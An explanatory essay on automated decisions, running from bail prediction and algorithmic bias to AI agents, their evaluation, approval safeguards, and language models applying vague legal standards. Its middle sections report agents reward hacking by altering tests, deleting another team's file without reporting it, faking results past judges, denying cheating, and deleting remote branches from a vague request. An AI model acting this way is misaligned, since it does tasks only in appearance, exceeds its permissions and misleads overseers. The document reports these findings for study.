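Oregon could not learn how the applicants it rejected would have done as students. The same gap in the evidence is more serious in bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a program could make these decisions better than New York City judges.

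"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" uses records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. A program learned from some of the cases to predict failure to appear in court, the only risk that New York law told judges to consider, and then ranked other defendants by that risk. Its inputs included the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race. Judges released about 74% of all defendants, and about 15% of those released failed to appear. Among the defendants the program placed in the riskiest 1%, judges had released nearly half, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

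Nobody could know whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. A judge might have jailed someone for a reason that was not in the records, such as the person's behaviour at the hearing. If so, jailed defendants could be worse risks than released defendants with identical records, and a program that released them would do more harm than its forecasts implied.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by using differences between judges. The courts assigned cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and use the program to choose the 10 with the highest predicted risk for jail. This leaves 80 released defendants, the same number the strict judge released, and the outcomes for both groups are known. In comparisons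 of this kind, the program's choices led to fewer failures to appear than the strict judges' choices.

This test doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, but it can't show what would happen if the program released someone whom even lenient judges had jailed. For a citywide estimate, the researchers assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same predicted risk. They then checked how the results changed if the jailed defendants were more dangerous than that.

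Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that the program could cut failures to appear in court by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear. At New York's rates, the second option would mean jailing about 15 of every 100 defendants instead of 26. The researchers also tested other outcomes, in case judges had been trying to prevent something else, and found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime. The program could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing.

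The study is good evidence that judges misranked many defendants. The size of the benefit is less certain because the estimate comes from a simulation. In a real court, judges might override the risk scores, and a large change in who is released could alter how defendants behave.

### When the target is not the aim

Bail decisions suit statistical prediction unusually well because New York law specified which outcome mattered and the courts recorded it. Many organisations have to predict a measure that only approximates the outcome they care about.

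US health systems use commercial programs to find patients with complex needs who would benefit from extra help, such as more attention from nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one that affected millions of patients. It used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a seemingly reasonable substitute for how ill they were. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients because Black patients had less access to care, so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to get the same score.

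A more accurate forecast of cost would have reproduced the same unfairness, because the problem was the choice to predict cost. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. Choosing a better target required data on illness, and someone first had to notice that cost and need differed.

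Predicting the right outcome may not be enough to settle a decision. *Prediction Policy Problems*, a 2015 article by Kleinberg, Obermeyer and two colleagues, illustrates this with rain. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because an umbrella works whatever caused the rain. Someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing brings rain, which a forecast can't show. Bail is close to the umbrella case, because a defendant in jail can't skip court. Extra medical help is closer to the rain dance, because the sickest patients may not be the ones it helps most.

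### The case against predictive optimisation

Some critics think these problems are common enough to put the whole practice in doubt. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) used the term "predictive optimisation" for systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and base a decision on the result. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, picked eight important applications and found the same flaws recurring.

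"Against Predictive Optimization" raises seven objections to basing decisions about people on predictions of their future. The outcome a system predicts may not match the decision-maker's aim, and predicting an outcome is different from knowing how to change it. The training cases may differ from the people the system later judges, and many events in people's lives are hard to predict however much data one has. Accuracy can differ between groups in ways that adjusting the program does not fix. People may be unable to challenge a score if they can't find out what produced it. Once they know which inputs count, they may change those inputs without changing what the system is meant to measure, for example by moving debts into a relative's name.

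In an early draft, Wang and colleagues concluded that such systems were presumptively illegitimate. In the published version, they say instead that the concerns cause predictive optimisation to "fail on its own terms" by undermining its promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They allow exceptions, but want the developer to show how a system avoids the flaws before anyone uses it.

Supporters of prediction reply that the alternative is usually a person with many of the same faults. A judge also has to guess how a defendant will behave, may be less accurate for some groups and can't fully explain the guess. Supporters therefore think it is fair to compare the program's errors with the judge's, as the bail study did. Dawes gave a similar answer to a university dean who dismissed the difference between the formula's correlation of 0.4 and the committee's 0.2 by saying, "Twice nothing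 is nothing." Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation explained, which was 16% for the formula and 4% for the committee. Dawes saw no reason to assume that anyone could predict the other 84%.

Meehl argued that it was unethical to predict with a less accurate, more expensive method, even if it felt warmer to the person making the prediction.

These replies are persuasive when somebody has to make a forecast anyway, but they do less to answer the objection that a decision should not depend on a forecast. A better prediction of who will fail to appear in court doesn't settle whether the state may jail people for things they have not yet done. It also doesn't help if the outcome to be predicted was badly chosen, since the human and the program could both be predicting the wrong thing.

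### When better prediction improves outcomes

Recent work has moved from how accurate a prediction is to what happens when an organisation acts on it. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe that designers often treat automated decisions as prediction problems, although deploying such a system is itself an intervention in people's lives. The paper's 35 authors include all four critics who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization* as well as researchers who build and test prediction methods, so the two camps partly agree on this point.

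An invented example shows why accuracy may not be the best thing to improve. An employment office has 1,000 new clients, of whom 150 will still be out of work in a year, and it can coach 100 clients. Choosing them at random would reach about 15 of the 150, while a simple model would reach 45. If coaching gets one in five of these people into work, the model raises the number who find work through coaching from 3 to 9.

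A better model that reaches 50 people adds one more success. The office could instead keep the simple model and coach 20 more clients. If 6 of those 20 were heading for long-term unemployment, that would add 1.2 successes. Or it could improve the coaching so that it works for one in four, which would add 2.25. The best choice depends on what each option costs, so the office can't decide from the model's accuracy alone.

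*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) examines the trade-off between better prediction and the capacity to help more people in programmes for those in greatest need. It uses mathematical models and data on long-term unemployment in Germany.

Wisconsin used a system that predicted which pupils were likely to drop out, so that schools could help them early. Perdomo and three colleagues examined nearly a decade of data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023) and found that the system ranked pupils accurately by risk. It may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect. They also argued that the state could have targeted help just as efficiently without a score for each pupil, by using information about schools and districts.

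## AI agents and tasks with no fixed procedure

Written rules and statistical prediction both require someone to decide in advance what the program will calculate. Nobody can do that for the decisions Simon called nonprogrammed, so whoever makes them must rely on general problem-solving ability. In 1960 only people had much of that ability. AI agents, which are language models that complete tasks by taking a series of actions with tools, now have enough of it to do some of this work. How much people can rely on them depends heavily on whether anyone can check the results.

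### How an agent works through a task

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, gave agents real freelance jobs in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In one job, a client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. An agent handles a job like this in roughly five steps.

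1. **Instruction.** The agent receives the client's brief and files, along with a description of the tools it may use. Nobody turns the job into conditions or a formula first.
2. **Plan.** The model writes a list of things to do, such as reading the measurements, drawing the walls and building the room in 3D. It can rewrite the list at any point.
3. **Tool use.** The model writes a command, such as an instruction to open a file or click a button. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result, often as a screenshot, and the model reads this before it writes the next command.
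4. **Checking.** The agent opens the finished drawing and compares it with the brief. If a wall is the wrong length, it goes back to the tools.
5. **Result.** The agent hands over the files, usually with a short account of what it did.

The Center gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. Agents tended to overrate their own work, so the researchers added a second agent as a critic. The critic inspected the files as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised them until the critic approved them or the budget ran out.

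This loop is the same for every job, but the model decides what to do within it. In Simon's terms, the agent handles the design phase and much of the choice phase. The client has already done most of the intelligence phase by noticing that the bathroom needs work and saying what a good result would include.

### The Remote Labor Index

The bathroom job is one of 240 projects that *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses to measure how much freelance work agents can do from start to finish. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Each has a brief, the input files and the product that a paid professional made from them. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours and charged a median of $200.

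Three people compare each agent's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

In October 2025, the best agent's work passed on 2.5% of projects. Some failures were crude, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. About 36% of the agents' deliverables were incomplete, and about 18% had corrupted files. By November 2026, the highest pass rate was 41.3%, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page about its newest AI model.

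| Agent or model | Automation rate | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

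Part of the early rise came from better tools, since the first agents had no critic and a different set of applications. Even so, an agent that matches a paid professional on two projects in five is doing a lot of work that nobody wrote a procedure for.

How long a job takes a person is a poor predictor of whether an agent can do it. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates did not fall on jobs that take people longer. Agents finished in minutes some coding jobs that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

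The projects are also easier to judge than much office work. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking with a client or team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as raising a website's position in search results. Their judges took an average of 11.4 minutes per project and agreed 94.4% of the time. Agreement was easy when almost all the agents' work failed, and the researchers expected it to drop as that work improved.

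### Research without a known answer

Unlike a client's brief, a research question doesn't describe the result it asks for. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton-led team gave agents the questions behind two unpublished studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the studies' original researchers rejected both results. The agents also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be.

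Agents do better when the aim is to improve a number. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image-recognition program to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one graphics processor. Fable 5 beat the existing record. The AI company Prime Intellect also had agents improve a training recipe against a fixed score. None of its runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked resembled published ones.

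Some real research jobs may not need a new method. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that an agent carried out the later stages of another model's training from a fairly loose instruction.

### Checking can stand in for a procedure

These results suggest that a task's structure is no longer the best guide to whether a machine can do it. It may matter more whether someone can easily and reliably check that the result is good.

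Mathematical proof is the clearest case. No practical procedure can find a proof of every theorem. A computer could test every possible string of symbols, but this would take far too long for most interesting theorems, and the search might never end if no proof existed. Checking a finished proof, however, is mechanical. In a proof checker such as Lean, mathematicians write each step in a formal language, and the program confirms that it follows from earlier steps by the rules of logic. Finding a proof therefore meets Simon's first condition for a well-structured problem, which requires a definite test and a mechanical way to apply it, but fails his sixth, which requires a practicable amount of search.

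A reliable check makes even a poor problem-solver useful. Suppose an agent finds a correct proof in 2% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one correct proof in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

and the checker picks it out from the failures.

A slightly unreliable check is much less useful than a perfect one. Suppose it passes every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, the agent produces 20 correct answers and 980 wrong ones, and 49 of the wrong ones pass. Only 20 of the 69 answers that pass, or 29%, are correct.

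The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the people who score freelance projects. It tuned the judge to match human scores on earlier AI models, then tested it on newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people passed 6.25%. Even if the judge passed everything the people did, about two-thirds of the work it accepted was not good enough. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was malformed. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right software to see this, and AI judges were bad at that for the same reason AI workers were. The judge was still useful for comparing AI models, because it ranked them in nearly the right order.

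Structure and ease of checking can come apart in both directions:

| | Cheap, reliable check | Costly, slow or uncertain check |
|---|---|---|
| **Known procedure** | Reordering a standard part | Calculating a pension from assets the applicant has declared |
| **No known procedure** | Finding a mathematical proof | Buying another company |

A board that buys a company may wait years to learn whether the purchase was a mistake, and it never learns what would have happened otherwise. An AI agent can draft the case for the purchase in an afternoon, but the board can't try many purchases and keep only the best one.

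Even when an answer is easy to check, the check can test the wrong thing. A proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Australian agencies had a similar problem when they tested software against their own business rules instead of the law. A check can also only reject bad answers, so people or agents still have to come up with good ones. Prime Intellect's agents had a fixed score to work towards but did not invent a fundamentally new method.

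### When agents cheat

An agent trying to pass a test may find a way to do so without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. A programming agent might alter the tests instead of fixing the program. The US standards agency NIST describes a related form, in which an agent solves a test problem using information it would not have in the real job.

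Gray Swan, a security startup, publishes its test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was lowest for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.8%, and was 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists more of Gray Swan's results, including 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

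The small differences among the top models are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance.

If those rates held in ordinary work, a firm that gave an agent 100 independent tasks and checked none could expect GPT-6.2 Astra to cheat on about one and Fable 5.2 on about four. The chance of at least one case of cheating would be about 55% for Astra (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) and over 98% for Fable 5.2. Real rates may be lower on tasks that offer no tempting shortcut, or higher on tasks where the only check is weak.

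Weak checks seem to encourage agents to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A firm that runs many agents on shared work may therefore need to remove a cheat from the shared record as well as reject it.

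Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute for checking. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit to cheating when asked. UK AISI used another language model to look for cheating in the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions. It treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases.

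Cheating also makes ability harder to measure. When the evaluation group METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. A successful cheat counts as a success until someone detects it, and it is harder to spot than an ordinary failure such as an empty file.

Records of what agents did are therefore valuable. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 cases involved both overstepping and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch all of these incidents. However, the collection can't include incidents that nobody noticed.

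### Which actions need approval

Checking an agent's work afterwards works when people can throw away a bad result. A wrong floor plan wastes an hour and some computing, but nobody can take back an email that a customer has read. The agent has to ask for approval before taking actions like that.

In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent listed the branches on a remote server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic designed its approval system to block such a command because the request was vague and the deletion could not be undone.

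Approval rules usually turn on whether someone can undo an action, how many people or systems it reaches, whether it spends money and whether it involves anyone outside the organisation. For an agent that helps with a firm's purchasing, the rules might look like this:

| Consideration | The agent goes ahead | A person approves first |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Editing a draft and keeping the old version | Deleting the only copy of a file |
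| Reach | Changing its own working copy | Changing a database the whole firm uses |
| Money | Comparing suppliers' prices | Paying more than a set limit |
| Outside contact | Drafting an email | Sending it to a supplier |

A fixed list of allowed commands can't settle every case, since the same delete command may remove a temporary file or a year of records. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, lets its agent always run the commands on such a list and runs some others in a sandbox, a closed-off space where they can do little harm. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, checks the rest. It blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue. Only about 7% of chats that use this system interrupt the user. Neither figure measures how many harmful actions the system lets through.

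Developers have a reason to have agents ask for permission less often. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, users approved 93% of agents' requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, or people may have stopped reading them.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) has the fullest data on real use, covering 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. About 80% of the actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is about 8,000 actions. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and the company could not see every check its customers used.

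People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. As they gain experience, users seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening.

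The agent can also stop on its own. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public complaints from users about failures of these arrangements. Of these, 17.2% involved destructive actions and 3.4% described irreversible or critical harm. People rarely post about an agent that behaved well, so the collection can't show how common such failures are.

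Most approval rules apply to each action separately, so they don't limit what many small actions add up to. An agent that needs approval only for payments above $100 could make fifty payments of $90 without asking anyone, so the firm also needs a limit on the daily total.

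## Vague standards and how machines apply them

Checking a machine's work requires a standard for good work, and many standards are vague. A licensing officer has to decide whether an applicant is a "fit and proper person", and a judge whether a driver took "reasonable care". Two competent people can read the same file and reach different answers without either making a clear mistake. This makes it hard to program a machine to apply the standard and to tell whether the machine has applied it well.

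### Moor's clear and fuzzy standards

The American philosopher James Moor addressed the second difficulty in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He argued that evidence must settle how well computers decide, and that the kind of evidence needed depends on the standard.

When a standard is clear, people can classify every decision as correct or incorrect. Moor's example is betting on horses. The horse either wins or doesn't, so a bettor who routinely picks winners is competent even if he can't explain how. If he keeps losing, good explanations don't make up for it. A record of results is enough to show competence, as long as it is trustworthy and covers a variety of races.

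Under a fuzzy standard, some decisions are hard to call correct or incorrect. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were right, but a colleague can read the reasons for each grade and judge whether they are sound. The fuzzier the standard, the less useful a track record is for judging decisions and the more the reasons matter. For most decisions, the standard is neither completely clear nor completely fuzzy.

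Moor used the medical program MYCIN to show that a computer could be tested under a fuzzy standard. MYCIN recommended antibiotics to doctors for patients with bacterial infections, often before a laboratory had identified the bacterium. It held more than 200 rules, each with a set of conditions and a conclusion. The doctor answered questions about test results, allergies and kidney function, and could ask to see the rules MYCIN had used to reach a conclusion. In an early evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

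That figure is hard to interpret unless we know how often experts accept one another's recommendations. Victor Yu and colleagues made that comparison in 1979, using ten cases of meningitis. Eight specialists rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them. They accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions and between 42.5% and 62.5% of those from each of five Stanford medical faculty members.

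The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had argued that computers should never be given the work of judges or psychiatrists, because they would always decide on bases that no human being should accept. Moor replied that a computer might one day give outstanding reasons for such decisions, and that people could evaluate those reasons as they would a human expert's. (He would withhold only decisions about our basic goals and values.)

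Moor's test works best when the stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision. MYCIN met this condition because it built its explanations from the rules it had just applied. Language models and human judges can give good reasons that have little to do with how they decided.

### Why definitions run out

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in 1958 why lawmakers can't remove all the vagueness from a law. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but may or may not cover a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart wrote that a general word has a core of settled cases and a penumbra of debatable ones. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this feature of legal language open texture.

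Hart gave two reasons why rules leave some cases unsettled. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. The people who banned vehicles from the park wanted quiet, but they hadn't considered how much of it they would give up for a child with an electric toy car. A more precise definition of "vehicle" can't show what they would have chosen, so someone has to make that choice when the case arises.

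Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, thought Hart had made even the core cases look too easy. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that the ban should apply. If Fuller was right, a program can't safely decide all the core cases by itself, because it also has to detect cases that only look ordinary.

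### When a precise rule is worth writing

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. "Do not drive faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco write in their work on language models that reasonableness calls for judgment and can't be settled by identifying "some explicit attribute".

The legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the costs of legal rules and standards in his 1992 article *Rules versus Standards*. For Kaplow, the main difference is when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this for a rule before people act, while a court does it for a standard afterwards, in each case that arises. A rule therefore costs more to write, and a standard costs more to apply. The costs of applying a standard include the legal advice people buy to comply with it.

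Suppose a rule costs R to write and r each time someone applies it, while a standard costs S to write and s to apply. Over n uses, the rule is cheaper when R + rn is less than S + sn, which means

n > (R − S)/(s − r).

If the rule costs $100,000 to write and $20 to apply, and the standard costs $10,000 to write and $200 to apply, the rule is cheaper after 90,000/180 = 500 uses. This is why speeding has precise rules, while negligence law, which covers every kind of accident, relies on standards.

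If a language model could apply the standard for $25 a case, the rule would be cheaper only after 90,000/5 = 18,000 uses, so lawmakers would have less reason to write one. But models can also make rules cheaper to write, which would give lawmakers more reason to write them. Neither calculation includes the cost of wrong decisions, which can be large if a simple rule fits its cases badly.

### Four ways to make a vague concept computable

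A city that licenses only "fit and proper" taxi drivers could automate that test in four ways, each of which loses something.

The simplest way for a machine to apply a vague standard is to replace it with a numerical cut-off, such as refusing anyone with a criminal conviction in the past five years. This costs little, and applicants can check for themselves whether they meet it. But it refuses someone convicted of shoplifting four years and eleven months ago and accepts someone convicted of assault five years and one month ago. It also leaves out everything except convictions.

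Fuzzy logic, which the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh introduced in the 1960s, replaces yes and no with a degree of membership between 0 and 1. (Despite the name, it has no special connection with Moor's fuzzy standards.) The city might treat a conviction as fully recent on the day of sentencing and lower the degree steadily to 0 over ten years. A four-year-old conviction is then recent to degree 0.6. To combine two conditions with "and", the usual method takes the lower degree. An applicant who is honest to degree 0.7 and a safe driver to degree 0.4 is therefore fit and proper to degree 0.4.

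This avoids the sudden jump at five years, but the city must still grant or refuse the licence. If it grants licences at 0.5 and above, this applicant fails. If the city had averaged the two degrees, the result would have been 0.55 and the applicant would have passed. The phrase "fit and proper" doesn't specify a method, so whoever designs the program chooses one, perhaps without realising it.

The city could instead train a classifier on human labels. Officers mark several thousand old applications as fit or unfit, and the program learns to reproduce their answers. This is statistical prediction, but of an opinion instead of a later event, so no outcome will ever show that the labels were wrong. If three out of five officers would approve an applicant, a majority label records a plain approval and hides the disagreement. The result also depends on who does the labelling. Patel and colleagues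 note that scholars have argued for decades that judgments of reasonableness may vary along demographic lines.

The last option is to give a language model the file and the standard in words. Nobody has to choose numbers or label old cases, and the model can give reasons and respond to facts that nobody foresaw, such as a conviction for taking part in a peaceful protest. Some early results reviewed in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) were encouraging. In one study, two researchers asked a GPT model which objects count as vehicles under Hart's park rule, and its answers matched people's reasonably well. In another, models' grades for law exams correlated with professors' grades at up to 0.93.

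The city loses control over how the machine reads the standard. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that small changes in wording altered models' interpretations of legal texts, and that even the best models were weak predictors of native speakers' judgments. It also describes an earlier experiment that rephrased each of five legal questions 2,000 times and found the answers unreliable. The city can regain some control by writing more detailed instructions. In exam grading, a more structured marking scheme brings the machine closer to a particular professor's approach, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* But a standard with enough detailed instructions is largely a rule, and somebody has to do the work of writing it.

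### Measuring vagueness by disagreement

The city can find out how vague its standard is by giving the same files to two officers who work separately. Suppose they assess 100 applications, with these results:

| | Second officer approves | Second officer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **First officer approves** | 40 | 10 |
| **First officer refuses** | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 80% of the files, but some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Each officer approves half the applications. If their choices were unrelated, both would approve 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the files and both would refuse another 25%, so they would agree on half. Cohen's kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

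κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. If two officers each approve 90% of applications, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them by chance, so 82% agreement would give a kappa of 0.

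A low kappa doesn't prove that the standard is vague, since the officers may have been careless. One way to check is to slip some of the same files back into each officer's pile a few months later. If officers often contradict their earlier answers, much of the disagreement is probably noise. If they stick to their answers and still differ from each other, they are reading the standard differently. A high kappa may reflect a prejudice the officers share.

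Professionals can disagree widely about the same case. In 1974, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge reported on a study in which 50 US federal judges set sentences for the same defendants from identical files. In one extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison with no fine to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. The judges may have differed partly because they disagreed about what punishment is for.

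Other inconsistencies are harder to defend. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites evidence that approving one asylum claim made approval of the next less likely. A well-known study of parole hearings, cited in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), found that favourable rulings became less common as a session went on and recovered after a meal break. Critics replied that the boards did not hear cases in random order, which could explain some of the pattern.

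Human disagreement also limits how well any machine can match people. On one set of legal questions, three language models differed from the average human answer by 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points. *Generative Gap Filling* calculates that a typical person differed from that average by 21 to 23 points. A model can therefore predict people's judgments poorly and still be about as close to the average as a typical person is.

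Courts may find even a rough prediction useful. Arbel (2025) notes in *The Silicon Reasonable Person* that judges who declare what ordinary people would think reasonable are often accused of relying on elite intuitions, and that only wealthy litigants can pay for surveys.

### Language models as judges

Judges have begun to consult language models. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, one US appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and the American Arbitration Association has developed a platform that uses AI to resolve disputes. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

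Posner and Saran (2025), in the first version of *Judge AI*, tested how a model would decide a whole case by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal by a general convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Two other researchers had already given the same case to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. The legal question was whether the general's help had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. Some participants received a precedent, an earlier court decision, that favoured upholding the conviction, and others received one that favoured overturning it. The case described the general either as remorseful and later working for reconciliation, or as unrepentant and mocking the tribunal. The experiment's designers treated only the precedent as legally relevant.

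The groups differed most when the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with about 91% of students and about 40% of judges. Overall, the defendant's character influenced the judges, and the precedent had no clear effect on them. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. In about 10% of their answers, the reasons pointed to the opposite decision, which never happened with GPT-4o.

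Legal scholars call the model's approach formalism, which means following the legal materials whatever the outcome. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to morality, policy and their own sense of justice. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a legal realist by telling it that real judges are swayed by sympathy and that it should consider sympathy too, but it still treated sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants alike. When they told it to use a legal realist approach in the case of the sympathetic general, it upheld the conviction every time and used policy arguments to defend the precedent. In 12 of 14 repeat tests with other models or settings, the results were also closer to the students' than to the judges', although a few models responded to sympathy.

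Judges rarely handle war crimes, so *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) turned to a car accident. The plaintiff's pain and other non-financial losses were worth $750,000, and the court had to choose between Kansas law, which capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which had no cap. In some versions the case was in Wyoming, where a rule required the court to apply the law of the place of the accident. In others it was in South Dakota, where a standard required the court to apply the law of whichever state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Posner and Saran took this to mean the state where both parties had lived.

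| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 US federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

GPT-5 made no errors in 200 runs, including runs in which the researchers reworded its instructions. Very different behaviour can produce equal scores. GPT-4.1 always followed the standard and never followed the rule, apparently because it always chose the state where the parties had lived.

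The judges' departures from the law also followed a pattern. They applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, although the law required it in 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured person full compensation. The cap, a numerical cut-off, cost this plaintiff two-thirds of her award. The shortfall was 17 percentage points under the standard and 8 under the rule, as one would expect if a standard gives judges more room to avoid a result they dislike.

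The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, who had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult. A bigger problem is that the answer key treats one answer as correct under a vague standard. Under South Dakota's standard, courts weigh where the injury happened, where the conduct that caused it took place, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. The state where both parties live is only "likely" to matter most. One judge chose Kansas law because the car rental, the accident and the plaintiff's treatment all took place there. Posner and Saran are not sure that such a decision is wrong.

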